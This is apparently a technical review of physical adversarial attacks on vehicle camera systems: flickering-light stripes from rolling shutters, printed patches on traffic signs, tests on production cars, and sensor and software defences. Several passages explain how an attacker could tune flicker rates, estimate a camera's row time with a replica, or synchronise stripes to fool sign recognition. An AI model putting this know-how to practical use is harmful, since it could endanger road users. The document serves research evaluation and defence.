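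An attack tuned for one combination of camera, image processing and model will probably fail on another. Cameras differ in row time and in how many sensor rows never appear in the picture, which changes the width of the stripes. They also set exposure by different rules, which changes the contrast. Their filters and image signal processors (ISPs) change the colours, and their frame timing changes where the stripes fall. Cropping, resizing and the model itself change how the stripes affect the output.

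An attack tuned for one camera can still work on another if the differences between them are small, or if the attacker knew about them and prepared for them. The differences between cameras, though real, are therefore not enough on their own to show that an attack will fail.

### The width of the stripes

This illustrative calculation does not come from any of the studies. It uses the row times that Köhler and colleagues give for a webcam and a surveillance camera, and it assumes a lamp that flickers at 900 Hz, or once every 1,111 microseconds.

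| | Webcam | Surveillance camera |
|---|---|---|
| Row time | 46.3 µs | 18.5 µs |
| Rows per flicker cycle | 24 | 60 |
| Time to record the visible rows | 33.3 ms | 20 ms |
| Flicker cycles in the picture | 30 | 18 |
| Rows per cycle after shrinking the picture to 360 rows | 12 | 20 |

In the full-size pictures, the stripes repeat 2.5 times as far apart on the surveillance camera. When the pictures are shrunk to 360 rows, the height Köhler and colleagues used for their object detectors, the ratio falls to 1.67.

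The webcam's row time is doubtful because it fits 720 rows, not the listed 1,080. With 1,080 rows, the row time would be 30.9 microseconds and the pattern would repeat every 36 rows. Shrinking the picture to 360 rows would still reduce the repeat to every 12 rows, so the model's input would be the same either way.

Köhler and colleagues' formula for the number of stripes explains why. If the lamp flickers at frequency $F$ and the camera records $r$ frames a second, the visible part of the picture contains

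$$\frac{F}{r}\cdot\frac{N_{visible}}{N_{total}}$$

cycles, where $N_{total}$ includes the rows that never appear. Only the fraction of visible rows matters, not their number. For a model that receives the whole picture at a fixed size, the important difference between cameras is therefore how long they take to record the visible rows.

An attacker who knows this can raise the flicker to 1,500 Hz, which would give the surveillance camera 30 cycles per picture, as many as the webcam records at 900 Hz. But the faster flicker loses more contrast during the exposure. If both cameras expose for 1/2000 s, the webcam keeps 70% of a sine wave's contrast at 900 Hz, while the surveillance camera keeps only 30% at 1,500 Hz. A stronger lamp could make up some of the difference, but no signal can give the surveillance camera equally sharp edges, because the same exposure blurs each edge across a larger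 part of its picture.

An attacker has to know the camera's timing to adjust the attack. Köhler and colleagues argue that datasheets usually provide enough information, but the documentation for their own surveillance camera didn't give the total number of sensor rows. An attacker who counted only the 1,080 visible rows would calculate a row time of 37 microseconds and expect the 900 Hz pattern to repeat every 30 rows, half the real distance.

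A replica camera is a better source for the row time than a datasheet. Sayles and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy a device similar to the victim's, and using it to record a light that flickers at a known rate would reveal the row time directly. The replica would have to run in the same mode as the victim's camera, because changing the resolution or frame rate can change the row time.

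An attacker could also design the signal to work across different row times. Sayles and colleagues averaged over phase offsets, colour errors and changes in viewpoint, but optimised for a single row time. Row time is adjustable in their simulation, so they could have drawn a new value at each optimisation step.

They accidentally allowed for some mismatch. When they enlarged the simulated object by up to 50%, the stripes stayed the same size and so became up to a third narrower relative to the object. The webcam and the surveillance camera differ by slightly more than that. The comparison is imperfect because enlarging the object didn't change the number of stripes in the picture, and that number may also affect the model's output.

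### Exposure and contrast

Cameras differ in lens aperture and sensitivity, so their exposure times differ in the same light. At 1,000 lux, the auto-exposure formula gives 250 microseconds for Köhler and colleagues' surveillance camera, which needs 0.25 lux-seconds of light. A camera that needs 1 lux-second, like the invented one in the earlier example, would expose for 1,000 microseconds. If a lamp's brightness varied as a 900 Hz sine wave, the stripes in the picture would retain 92% of the flicker's contrast on the surveillance camera but only 11% on the other.

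The datasheet was more useful here. When Köhler and colleagues used it to calculate the surveillance camera's exposure, the colour distributions of the resulting pictures correlated at 0.99 or higher with those of pictures taken on auto-exposure. Adding 60 microseconds to the calculated exposure lowered the correlations to between 0.95 and 0.99. They chose 60 microseconds because it was the smallest error at which they noticed a considerable change in brightness, so the check provides little evidence about smaller errors.

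Köhler and colleagues also calculated how a wrong exposure estimate would change the height of a stripe. In the worst case, the attacker assumes a very short exposure but the camera uses a very long one, which makes the stripe more than four times as tall as planned. In about 70% of cases, the stripe was between half and twice its planned height. They conclude that an attacker who makes an educated guess can predict the result quite well.

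These figures come from their formula, not from new recordings. The 70% includes combinations of assumed and real exposures that someone with a light meter could rule out, so it isn't the probability that an attacker will get within a factor of two.

The error in the stripe's height depends strongly on the length of the flash. With the shortest flashes tested, the worst case was 6 times the planned height on the webcam and 11 times on the surveillance camera. With the longest, it fell to 3 times on the surveillance camera. A long flash accounts for more of the stripe's height, so an error in the estimated exposure matters less. Longer flashes also hid more objects, so the settings that best tolerated a wrong estimate were among the most effective.

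A factor of two could still ruin a targeted attack. If the attacker has arranged several coloured stripes to produce the label "perfume", doubling their height makes them run into each other. A stripe meant to hide a pedestrian may work just as well or better at twice the height.

For targeted attacks, the best way to handle different exposure times is to prepare a signal for each common one, as Sayles and colleagues suggest. The signal doesn't have to match the camera's exposure exactly, because those that Guo and colleagues tested still worked despite moderate errors.

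Prepared signals help against only one camera at a time. If two different cameras watch the same object, the lamp can emit only one signal, and a compromise between the two may work on neither camera.

### Filters and image processing

The same light can produce different colours on two cameras. An infrared-blocking filter can block an infrared attack completely, as it did for Kühr and colleagues. With visible light, the differences are smaller and come from the sensor's colour filters and the ISP's colour correction.

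Sayles and colleagues included random colour errors in their optimisation to cover moderate colour differences on their phone. Another camera's colours could fall outside that range. Widening the range might weaken the attack, since the optimisation failed to converge when ambient light varied widely.

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* uses an ISP-specific attack to show that image processing alone can determine whether an attack works. Phan and colleagues assumed that their classifier was more than 70% accurate on ordinary pictures from every ISP, so poor image quality would not explain the errors. Their attack succeeded 92% of the time on the ISP it targeted, a hardware processor for cars. A physical version, aimed at particular camera lenses, succeeded 90% of the time.

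The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate an ISP. Its pictures looked similar to the real ones, but attacks calculated with it often failed on the real ISP. The researchers then added trial perturbations to the images they wanted to attack, ran them through the real ISP and trained the network further on the results. This raised the success rate.

The failed imitation is evidence against the idea that an attacker can substitute a similar camera. Two ISPs can respond differently to a small perturbation even if their pictures look alike to a person. An attacker who depends on fine details needs the same ISP, or at least many pairs of raw readings and finished pictures from it.

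It is less clear how far this applies to stripes. Phan and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, whereas stripes can be strong and many rows high. Noise reduction that removes a faint pattern may hardly alter a broad, bright band. The researchers also designed their perturbations to fail on other ISPs, so the experiment shows that such failure is possible, but not how often an attack designed without that goal would fail.

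### Where the stripes fall

Frame rate matters whenever an attack has to keep its stripes in the same place from frame to frame. Of the seven rolling-shutter cameras in Köhler and colleagues' trial, two ran at 30 frames a second, two at 25 and three at 24. A signal that repeats 30 times a second stays still on the 30 fps cameras if the rates match exactly. On a 25 fps camera, it repeats 1.2 times per frame, so the pattern shifts by a fifth of its length each frame and returns to the same place every fifth frame. On a 24 fps camera, it shifts by a quarter of its length each frame.

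A simple flicker can avoid this if its frequency is a multiple of each target camera's frame rate. The 900 Hz lamp in the worked example would leave stationary stripes on both the webcam and the surveillance camera, although their spacing would differ. This method limits the length of more complicated patterns. To stay still at both 25 and 30 frames a second, the whole pattern has to repeat at least 150 times a second, so it can be at most 144 rows long on the webcam.

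Small errors in the frame rate are less serious. Köhler and colleagues give the example of a camera that runs at 30.0025 frames a second instead of 30. At the webcam's row time, the stripes would drift by less than two rows a second, which the researchers consider negligible for a short attack.

Instead of trying to control the position, an attacker can also optimise for average success over all phase offsets, as Sayles and colleagues did. This is probably the strongest objection to the premise about frame timing, because offsets vary even between two photographs from the same camera. The method works less well if the attacker needs the same wrong answer throughout a video, because Guo and colleagues found that neighbouring offsets could lead to different wrong answers.

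GhostStripe2 takes its timing from spikes in the current of the victim's camera, so it avoids this problem if the attacker knows the delay between a spike and the start of a frame. Guo and colleagues tested whether a delay measured on one camera would work on another of the same model.

The researchers placed a camera in a dark room and switched on an LED at a set delay after each spike, which left a bright stripe in the picture. They made a timing profile of the camera from the stripe's position at different delays, then used it to place stripes on a second unit of the same model. The stripes landed within 6 rows of the intended position in a picture of 1,088 rows. When they repeated the test on two units of another model, using a profile made for that model, the largest error was 3 rows.

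An error of 6 rows is small for this attack. The researchers optimised the signal for offsets of up to 10% of the sign's height, so the error alone stays within that range if the sign covers at least 60 rows. In the earlier example of an approaching car, a 75 cm sign covers 100 rows at 30 metres.

However, each test used two cameras of the same model, with the same sensor design, row time and image processing, so the results don't show whether an attack transfers between models. The researchers also compared only the position of a stripe. The results support using a replica to prepare an attack, at least for timing, but two units of each model are too few to show how much timing varies across a production run.

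### What reaches the model

Two cameras can record identical stripes and still give the model different inputs. Traffic sign software classifies only the crop that contains the sign, and the height of that crop in rows depends on the lens. On the camera in the approaching-car example, the sign covers 150 rows at 20 metres. A lens with half the focal length would reduce this to 75 rows, but the stripes would stay the same height because their height depends on timing. A signal made to fill the 150 rows would put only half of its pattern on the sign.

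Guo and colleagues write that GhostStripe usually doesn't work against cameras with other specifications, such as focal length, exposure, sensor size and mounting height. This fits the geometry, but it is their judgement, made while discussing possible defences, and they give no success rates for it.

An attacker who knows the lens and sensor can calculate the sign's size in the picture and adjust the signal. But the attacker must measure each car's distance, and the method doesn't help if two cars with different lenses approach together. Averaging over object sizes is simpler, but in Sayles and colleagues' simulations, the attack remained stable only while the object filled more than about a tenth of the picture.

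The recognition model also affects whether an attack works. When Yan and colleagues tested two traffic light recognition systems with the same five cameras, the laser changed green to red in an average of 42% of cases for one system and 66% for the other, although the red-to-green averages were almost equal. If an attack works on one commercial product but not another, the camera may not be the reason. To measure how well an attack transfers between cameras, researchers have to keep the model, software settings and scene the same.

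Attackers usually respond to this problem by obtaining a copy of the victim's model or optimising the attack for several models at once. Either approach could help against a product whose software the attacker knows, but neither makes the stripes more alike across cameras.

### Goals that need less precision

The argument that attacks do not transfer between cameras is weakest for untargeted attacks. Domeke and colleagues classify rolling-shutter attacks as needing to be fitted to the victim's camera, whereas Köhler and colleagues say their attacker can work without knowing the camera's parameters. Both can be right if they are describing attacks with different goals. Forcing one particular wrong answer requires the camera to record a particular pattern, but any stripes that are bright and numerous enough can make a detector miss some objects.

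A light that works despite differences in timing can still affect cameras differently. Domeke and colleagues did not fit their pulsed flashlight, FLASH, to each camera, and it darkened some cameras' pictures and brightened others'. A brighter picture could be a failure for an attacker who wants to make people hard to see.

Köhler and colleagues didn't measure how often the attack hid objects on each of their seven cameras. Their main experiment combined stripes from the surveillance camera with videos from other cameras to make 7 million frames, so it tested one camera's stripes on many scenes. A real attack on those other cameras would have produced stripes with their own spacing, contrast and colour.

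Their results do suggest that an untargeted attack could tolerate a moderate change of camera. At the faster flicker rates, stripes of several heights and strengths hid objects in random positions. The share of objects hidden still varied with exposure and flicker rate, so another camera could easily lower it.

### Tests with more than one camera

The most direct test has been on printed patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a pattern that would hide people from a detector whichever camera recorded it. They argue that physical attacks were unstable and hard to reproduce because earlier work had ignored the camera.

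Their method uses a neural network that simulates an ISP with adjustable settings. One part of the program changes the patch to make the attack more effective, while another changes the ISP's settings to make it less effective. In simplified form, if $p$ is the patch, $\theta$ the settings and $S$ the attack's success, the program looks for

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\theta}\;S(p,\theta).$$

Expectation over transformation would instead maximise the average of $S$. An attack with a high average $S$ can still fail badly on one camera, and the search for the worst settings is meant to prevent that.

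Wei and colleagues report that their patch concealed people across six devices, two cameras and four smartphones. They compared it with a patch from an earlier method, T-SEA, on the same devices, and controlled the scene to keep other influences out. The result is good evidence that an attacker can prepare for differences in image processing, at least if the pattern is printed.

Stripes are a harder problem than printed patches. A patch keeps its shape and its place on the person in every picture, so the simulated ISP only has to alter how it looks. A lamp's signal has no fixed shape until a camera records it, so a similar method for stripes would have to search for the worst row time, exposure and phase offset as well as the worst colour processing. There may be no signal that works well under so many conditions.

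Most of Zimmer and colleagues' infrared patterns also worked on a second camera. These patterns are closer to a rolling-shutter attack than the printed patches are, because they consist of light. But the light was steady, so both cameras recorded the same shapes on the sign regardless of their row times. Like the printed patches, the infrared patterns avoid the main difficulty of such an attack.

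For rolling-shutter patterns, no published study appears to have optimised a signal on one camera model and then measured its success on another. Sayles and colleagues used one phone for their physical tests. Guo and colleagues ran their full attack on one camera model and propose tests on more vehicle cameras as future work. They also used a second model in the laboratory, but their system took its timing from that second camera.

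Yan and colleagues attacked five cameras, and success rates varied widely between them. It is unclear from their conference slides whether they reused one camera's settings on another. If they chose the best settings for each camera, the differences show how vulnerable each was to an attack tuned for it, not how well an attack transfers between cameras.

In a fairly simple direct test, two cameras would record the same object side by side, at the same time and under the same signal, and one model would classify both sets of pictures. Researchers could then report how often stripes appeared, how closely the stripes matched and how often the model made the same mistake. They would also need pictures with random stripes, because otherwise the attack could appear to transfer to a camera when any flicker would make the model fail on that camera's pictures.

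## What laboratory tests show about deployed systems

An attack that makes a vision model fail on every picture in a laboratory can still have no effect on a car, because the car's software combines many pictures, may compare them with a map or another sensor, and acts only under certain conditions. Experiments with stripes and flashes vary widely in how much of this processing they include, so a success rate of 90% in one study can be weaker evidence of a risk to cars than a rate of 40% in another.

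### Five kinds of test

This table ranks the tests by how much they can establish about a system in use, starting with the weakest:

| Kind of test | What success establishes | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated stripes | Some pattern that a rolling shutter could record makes the model fail | The real lamp, sensor and image processing |
| Recorded stripes laid over video | Stripes from a real camera make the model fail on many scenes | The camera's reaction to the light, and saturation where stripes and bright surfaces meet |
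| Live capture of a still scene | Light, camera and model produce the error together | Changes in distance and angle, drifting stripes, errors in aim |
| Live capture from a moving vehicle | The error survives an approach | Tracking, memory, maps, other sensors and the driver |
| Complete commercial product | The product itself gives a wrong output | Other products, places and software versions |

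Moving from simulation to a real light source can change which mistake the model makes. When Kühr and colleagues simulated their infrared display on a stop sign, ResNet-50's top wrong answer was "road work". When they used the real display, a full disc mostly produced "no vehicles". They attribute the difference mainly to the sign's red, which looked different in the physical tests because of reflections and white balance. Their attack still worked because any wrong answer counted, but an attacker who needed "road work" would have failed.

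Köhler and colleagues measured how often their attack hid objects by overlaying stripes from a real sensor on video, so the camera never recorded the stripes and the scene together. A live capture does record both together, but attacking a moving vehicle also introduces errors in timing, tracking and aim.

Tests of a complete product rank highest because the product's output is what matters to the user, but they also explain the least. If an attack on a car fails, outsiders can't tell whether the camera didn't capture the pattern, the detector wasn't affected by it, or later software corrected the mistake. A successful attack can be just as hard to interpret, as Domeke and colleagues found when openpilot's path disappeared under FLASH.

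Some experiments don't fit neatly into the ranking. A driving simulator can run a whole driving system, but its camera is artificial. Guo and colleagues think simulation is probably the only safe way to test whether their stripes could cause an accident. They did not try it because, to their knowledge, the publicly available driving agents respond to traffic lights but not to signs they read on the road. The FLASH tests used a complete product, a Wyze security camera, but measured the picture and the camera's own response to it, not recognition errors.

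### Many frames, one decision

Most studies of camera attacks count the share of frames that a model misreads. A vehicle bases each decision on many frames, so this share can differ greatly from how often the vehicle decides wrongly. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time. Some of these attacks had no effect once the tests included tracking, planning and control.

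The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose a classifier misreads a sign in 95% of frames, each frame is independent of the others, and the camera records 45 frames. The chance of at least one correct reading is

$$1-0.95^{45}\approx 0.90.$$

Guo and colleagues measured the stability of their results over windows of 1.5 seconds, the length of 45 frames at 30 frames a second. They took this window length from the traffic light software in Baidu's Apollo.

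Whether one correct reading helps the car depends on how the software combines frames. Under the same assumptions, three possible rules give very different results:

| The software accepts the true sign after | Chance that it does so |
|---|---|
| One correct frame | 90% |
| Three correct frames in a row | 0.5% |
| Correct readings in most of the 45 frames | Almost zero |

It is hard to hide a sign from a system that accepts signs after one frame, but such a system will also accept a single false reading. The same attack could therefore fail to hide a sign from one car and succeed against another that uses the same camera and classifier but needs more frames to accept a sign.

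Consecutive frames in a real run are correlated because they show the sign at almost the same size, under almost the same light, and often with similar stripes. If the classifier misreads one, it will probably misread the next. In the extreme case, it misreads all 45 frames in 95% of runs and reads all 45 correctly in the other 5%. The share of misread frames is still 95%, but the chance of at least one correct reading in a run is 5%, compared with 90% if the frames were independent.

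Synchronised attacks exploit this dependence. GhostStripe keeps the same stripes on the sign, which makes consecutive frames more alike, so an error in one frame tends to persist. Its untargeted version seems to have failed mostly in a minority of runs. An attacker who wants one car to miss one sign would prefer that to an attack that fails in every fifth frame of every run.

Even synchronised stripes may not fool the classifier for the whole approach. GhostStripe2 was weakest when the sign first came into view, and the classifier still read about 22% of frames correctly at that point. At 10 km/h, the car takes about a third of a second to cover one metre, and the camera records 11 frames in that time. On average, the classifier would read two or three of them correctly. If the car's software stores a sign after a single correct reading, it would register the stop sign before the attack reached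 full strength.

### Printed patches on four production cars

In the most informative test on production cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) used printed patches to try to hide traffic signs from the sign-recognition systems of four cars. They presented the study, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. None of their attacks used light or exploited camera timing.

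The four cars came from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra and a Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and a Hyundai Tucson from 2024. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested or which results belong to which car. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and one read both.

The researchers chose three earlier attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already fooled models other than those it was prepared on. None of the original teams had published their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. They prepared each one on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the resulting patches for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. The three attacks, two detectors and five pairs of car and sign made 30 combinations.

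The researchers drove each car towards the sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away. They tested on sunny afternoons, in measured light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux, and repeated each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign. These cars display a new speed limit only as they pass the sign.

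Without a patch, every car displayed the sign every time. Of the 30 combinations tested with a patch, 28 never hid the sign and two hid it in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. The two successful attacks, one using RP2 and the other SIB, were both against the stop sign on the car that read both kinds of sign.

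Earlier success rates did not predict which attacks would work best on the commercial cars. FTE had the highest reported success on unfamiliar models (89.8%) and had fooled one commercial car in its original study, but it failed against all four cars here. RP2 had the lowest (18.9%) but succeeded in one combination. The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% also reflects two changes. The cars used different models from those in the original papers, and the researchers counted displayed signs instead of misread frames.

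Three runs are too few to be sure about any one combination. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 failures may come from attacks that sometimes work. The researchers respond that the car has many chances to detect the sign in each run, and that the daylight would have changed over many more runs.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems generous, because it counts all the cars sold by the five possible brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands. The low test speed may have made the attacks look weaker. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the sign readers had far more time than usual to recognise the sign.

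### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues parked each car, displayed an ordinary sign in front of it for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, even after a minute. Object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually keeps a result for less than three seconds, so these cars apparently stored the sign's location until they had passed it.

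An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work throughout the approach. An attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there has to work only once. The researchers describe this by dividing the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in each stretch with probability $x$, its chances over the whole approach are

$$P_{hide}=x^m,\qquad P_{appear}=1-(1-x)^m.$$

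If an attack has a probability of $x=0.8$ of working in each of five independent stretches, it hides a sign 33% of the time, because it must work in all five. An attack that creates a false sign succeeds more than 99.9% of the time, because it only has to work in one.

They then printed the hiding attacks again and tested them outdoors on the research models for which the original teams had designed them. They measured the share of frames in which the model missed a stop sign at distances of up to 30 metres and used a more general version of the formula to estimate success against a car with memory:

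| Attack | Average share of frames | Lowest share in any 5-metre range | Estimated success against memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but it was less effective between 5 and 10 metres, which would give the car time to detect the sign and store the detection.

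The formula behind these estimates treats the share of missed frames in a stretch as the chance that the sign stays hidden for the whole stretch. This overstates the attacker's chances if the cars need only one correct frame to memorise a sign. They may need more, as the memory test did not try displays shorter than one second. The formula also treats the stretches as independent, which understates the attacker's chances if successes come in long runs.

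Memory clearly exists in these cars, but the study doesn't show that it caused the attacks to fail. The car without memory resisted all six patches, and the only car fooled by any patch had it. The differences between the cars must therefore have another cause, perhaps their detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

A car's memory of earlier sign readings could either help or hinder attacks that use rolling-shutter stripes. GhostStripe makes a sign-recognition system read one sign as another. Wang and colleagues discuss this kind of attack but did not test it. They reason that the result for a speed limit sign would depend on whether the car keeps its first reading or its latest one. GhostStripe2 produced its chosen reading much less often at long range than close to the sign, so a car that keeps its first reading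 would be harder to fool than one that keeps its latest. Guo and colleagues suggest that newer readings may replace older ones, but they did not test this on a car.

### When partial success is enough

*AD$^2$* (2026) examines end-to-end driving models, which turn camera pictures into driving decisions without a separate stage for reading signs. In a simulator, disturbing only some of the frames was enough to make these models drive significantly worse. The car's response in this experiment affected what its camera captured next, which the paper says is still rare in research on attacks.

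Pavlitska and colleagues tested their printed patches on a research car while it drove itself, with mixed results. The car, based on an Audi Q5, used two camera streams, each with its own detector, along with information from earlier frames and a map of the traffic lights. At junctions with several relevant lights, attacking one had no effect because the car relied on the others. At junctions with a single light, the patch slightly lowered the system's confidence under a clear sky and sometimes made it misread red as green under cloud.

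At medium distances, the system misread the red light as green reliably enough that the car continued towards it without slowing down. Closer than 7 metres, the system sometimes identified the colour correctly, and the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking hard. Within 2 metres it consistently detected red, but by then the car could not stop before the line. Counting this as a failed attack because the last frames were correct would ignore the fact that the car still crossed the line on red.

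A driver or an automatic safety function may also step in. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated both in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They stress that timely intervention matters for preventing accidents and that interventions can conflict. A collision rate from a simulator therefore depends partly on how quickly the simulated driver reacts.

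### Current vehicles and use outside research

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign reader, using printed signs under real driving conditions. But no published study appears to have tested an attack that exploits camera timing on a complete production car. Guo and colleagues used a vehicle camera with their own classifier, and Kühr and colleagues chose to test only recognition models because planning and control differ so much between vehicles. The openpilot test came closest, but openpilot ran on an add-on device and the car was parked.

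The four-car study's procedure would work well for such a test, although stripes would be hard to produce in its lighting. By the 25% rule used earlier, a lamp would have to add more than 6,000 lux to the sign.

*PaniCar* (2025) reports that ordinary emergency vehicle lights, which nobody intended as an attack, disrupted detectors that researchers ran on footage from a 2023 Tesla and other products. The detectors were not the products' own software, so the result doesn't show how the Tesla itself would have reacted.

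These experiments show what researchers could do to equipment they had chosen. They are not evidence that anyone has used these attacks outside research. Such use would be hard to document, because timed light leaves no mark on a sign or a lens, and the stripes exist only in the recording, which the system may not keep. Even stripes in a saved recording would not prove an attack, because mains lamps and dimmed LEDs also produce them.

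### What a reproducible report should state

A second laboratory can repeat a camera attack only if it knows how the first one formed the picture. A report should give at least these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sensor, lens filter and firmware version | An update can change the exposure or image processing, and a filter can block infrared light |
| Row time and how the researchers measured it | It sets the width of the stripes, and a count that omits hidden rows gives the wrong value |
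| Exposure mode, exposure time and gain | Auto-exposure can change all the stripes during a test |
| ISP settings, including HDR, anti-flicker and resizing | They can weaken a pattern or create a different fault |
| Light level at the object, with the attack light on and off | It shows how strong the attack light was compared with the ambient light |
| Distance, angle and the object's height in rows | They determine how much of the pattern falls on the object |
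| Results with control lights | They separate the effect of timing from that of brightness |
| Every trial, including failures | The best runs alone say little about the usual result |
| Results on cameras not used for tuning | They show whether the attack works beyond one device |

The infrared display's effect depended on the light level. With two bright sectors on the stop sign at 15 metres, Kühr and colleagues' ConvNeXt classifier misclassified 97% of frames indoors but only 0.21% at night under car headlights. The sign, distance, display pattern and classifier were the same in both tests. The researchers explain that the camera could not record the two sectors accurately at night.

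Tests of flickering-light attacks need more than one control. Researchers can turn the attack light off to check whether the equipment itself causes errors, as Kühr and colleagues did with their spinning display. A steady light of the same average brightness shows whether the flicker matters, and random flicker shows whether the particular pattern does. The indoor FLASH tests included all three comparisons.

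Each existing study supplies part of this list. Guo and colleagues state the row time and the planned exposure, but not the light level in their road test. Wang and colleagues report the light level and the number of runs, but their agreement with the manufacturers prevents other researchers from checking the results on the same car. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the exact model and software version after the manufacturer has fixed the problem.

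Researchers should also publish the model's output for every frame, in order, along with the distance to the object. An average success rate of 80% could mean that the attack failed in every fifth frame or that it failed completely in every fifth run. With the full sequence, others could work out how the attack would affect a car that requires three matching frames, takes a majority vote or stores the first sign it recognizes.

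## Defences in the sensor, the software and the vehicle

An attack with timed light works only if the sensor records the light as stripes, the model misreads the picture and the vehicle acts on the mistake. Manufacturers can intervene at any of these points. Changing the sensor can stop the stripes from forming, but this usually requires a new camera. Software can protect cameras already in use, though it has to work with pictures that contain the stripes.

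### Ordinary LED signs already cause trouble

Car makers have to deal with flicker even if nobody attacks their cameras. LED signs, traffic lights and car lamps often flicker, and a short exposure can miss the moments when they are lit. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in camera images of electronic speed limits and message boards at roadworks, parts of digits go missing, words are cut short, and characters come and go between frames. A rolling shutter makes this worse.

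Suppose an LED sign lights up 90 times a second, for about 1.1 milliseconds each time. A pixel row exposed for 1 millisecond would catch some of that light only 19% of the time. If the sign covers 100 rows and each row starts 30 microseconds after the one before, the camera scans the sign in 3 milliseconds, about a quarter of the LED's cycle. The whole sign would be dark in just over half of the frames.

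This fits an observation by Imatest (2020), a maker of camera-testing software, that LED signs and car lamps often seem to blink on and off in video, while bands appear mainly on surfaces lit by a flickering lamp. According to Image Engineering's *Image Quality Factors*, the car industry calls the first effect illuminant flicker and the second reflectance flicker. They correspond roughly to attacks that shine light into the lens and attacks that light the scene.

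The sensor manufacturer onsemi warns that flicker can confuse software that reads digital speed signs, traffic lights or brake lights, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to reduce it. Ordinary flicker also makes attacks harder to detect, because software that treats every band as an attack would raise false alarms near harmless lamps.

### Global shutters and shuffled rows

A global shutter removes the timing differences that create stripes, but an attacker can still dazzle the camera. A global shutter also wouldn't protect a camera that merges several exposures taken one after another, because the attacker's light could change between them.

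Global-shutter sensors cost more, and Köhler and colleagues note that the cost rises dramatically for existing products, whose owners would have to replace the cameras.

Yan and colleagues proposed keeping the rolling shutter but exposing the rows in a random order. A flash would then brighten rows scattered across the picture instead of a solid band. In a simulation, this broke up a laser stripe and spread it over the whole image. They conclude that the attack would be ineffective, but they give only example pictures, not recognition rates.

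Shuffling spreads the attacker's light without removing any of it. Suppose a flash brightens a tenth of the rows, and the software then merges every twelve rows into one. On average, about 28% of the merged rows would contain no bright row and 11% would contain three or more. This unevenness would leave fine, irregular lines across the picture, which could still disturb an object detector. In Köhler and colleagues' tests, many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones.

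Moving objects would also look worse. Neighbouring rows normally start their exposures a few tens of microseconds apart, so a moving vertical edge appears slanted but smooth. If the rows were exposed in a random order, neighbouring rows could start almost a whole frame apart, and the edge would look ragged. Guo and colleagues add that manufacturers would face new design requirements and extra costs.

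Yan and colleagues also suggested starting each frame at a random row, but did not simulate it. The stripe would stay solid but jump to a new position in every frame, so it would cover a traffic light only occasionally. This could protect software that requires the same result in several frames before acting. It would do little against laser stripes that can hide objects wherever the stripes fall, or against the signals that Sayles and colleagues optimised for every phase offset.

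### Sensors built for flickering lights

The simplest way to capture a flickering LED is to expose for longer than its dark phase, which lasts 10 milliseconds in the example above. Such an exposure would also nearly erase fast stripes. By the sine-wave formula, less than 4% of a 900 Hz lamp's contrast would survive. The attack on the coffee mug and the targeted attack on the traffic sign both failed at much shorter exposures.

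But in daylight, an ordinary pixel would saturate during such a long exposure, and moving objects would blur. If the car approaching a sign in the earlier example were 10 metres away and driving at 100 km/h, the sign's top edge would move about 15 rows during a 10-millisecond exposure and about 1.5 rows during a 1-millisecond exposure.

OMNIVISION's *Solving Automotive LED-Flicker & HDR Imaging Challenges* lists three ways to get around this problem:

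- A lateral overflow integration capacitor (LOFIC) stores charge that would otherwise saturate the pixel, which allows a longer exposure.
- Chopping uses added components to filter the image signal.
- A split pixel captures several images at the same time instead of one after another.

The methods can be combined. *HDR image sensor with LFM and reduced Motion Blur* (Bitan and Hamami, 2020), a patent assigned to Samsung, describes a pixel with two photodiodes, one with a longer exposure and one that collects light in separate fragments. The fragments can cover more of an LED's cycle without the blur of one long exposure.

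Split pixels could also help against FLASH, the pulsed flashlight attack on merged exposures, because they leave little or no time between exposures for the light to change. Domeke and colleagues didn't test a split-pixel sensor.

Some evidence suggests that flicker reduction works on ordinary lights. In a 2015 paper on a test chip, Silsby showed that the chip could record all the information on an LED sign that was unreadable in an ordinary picture. The chip also reduced flicker from fluorescent lamps, and the demonstrations included outdoor scenes. But the chip's developer ran these demonstrations, so they are not an independent comparison.

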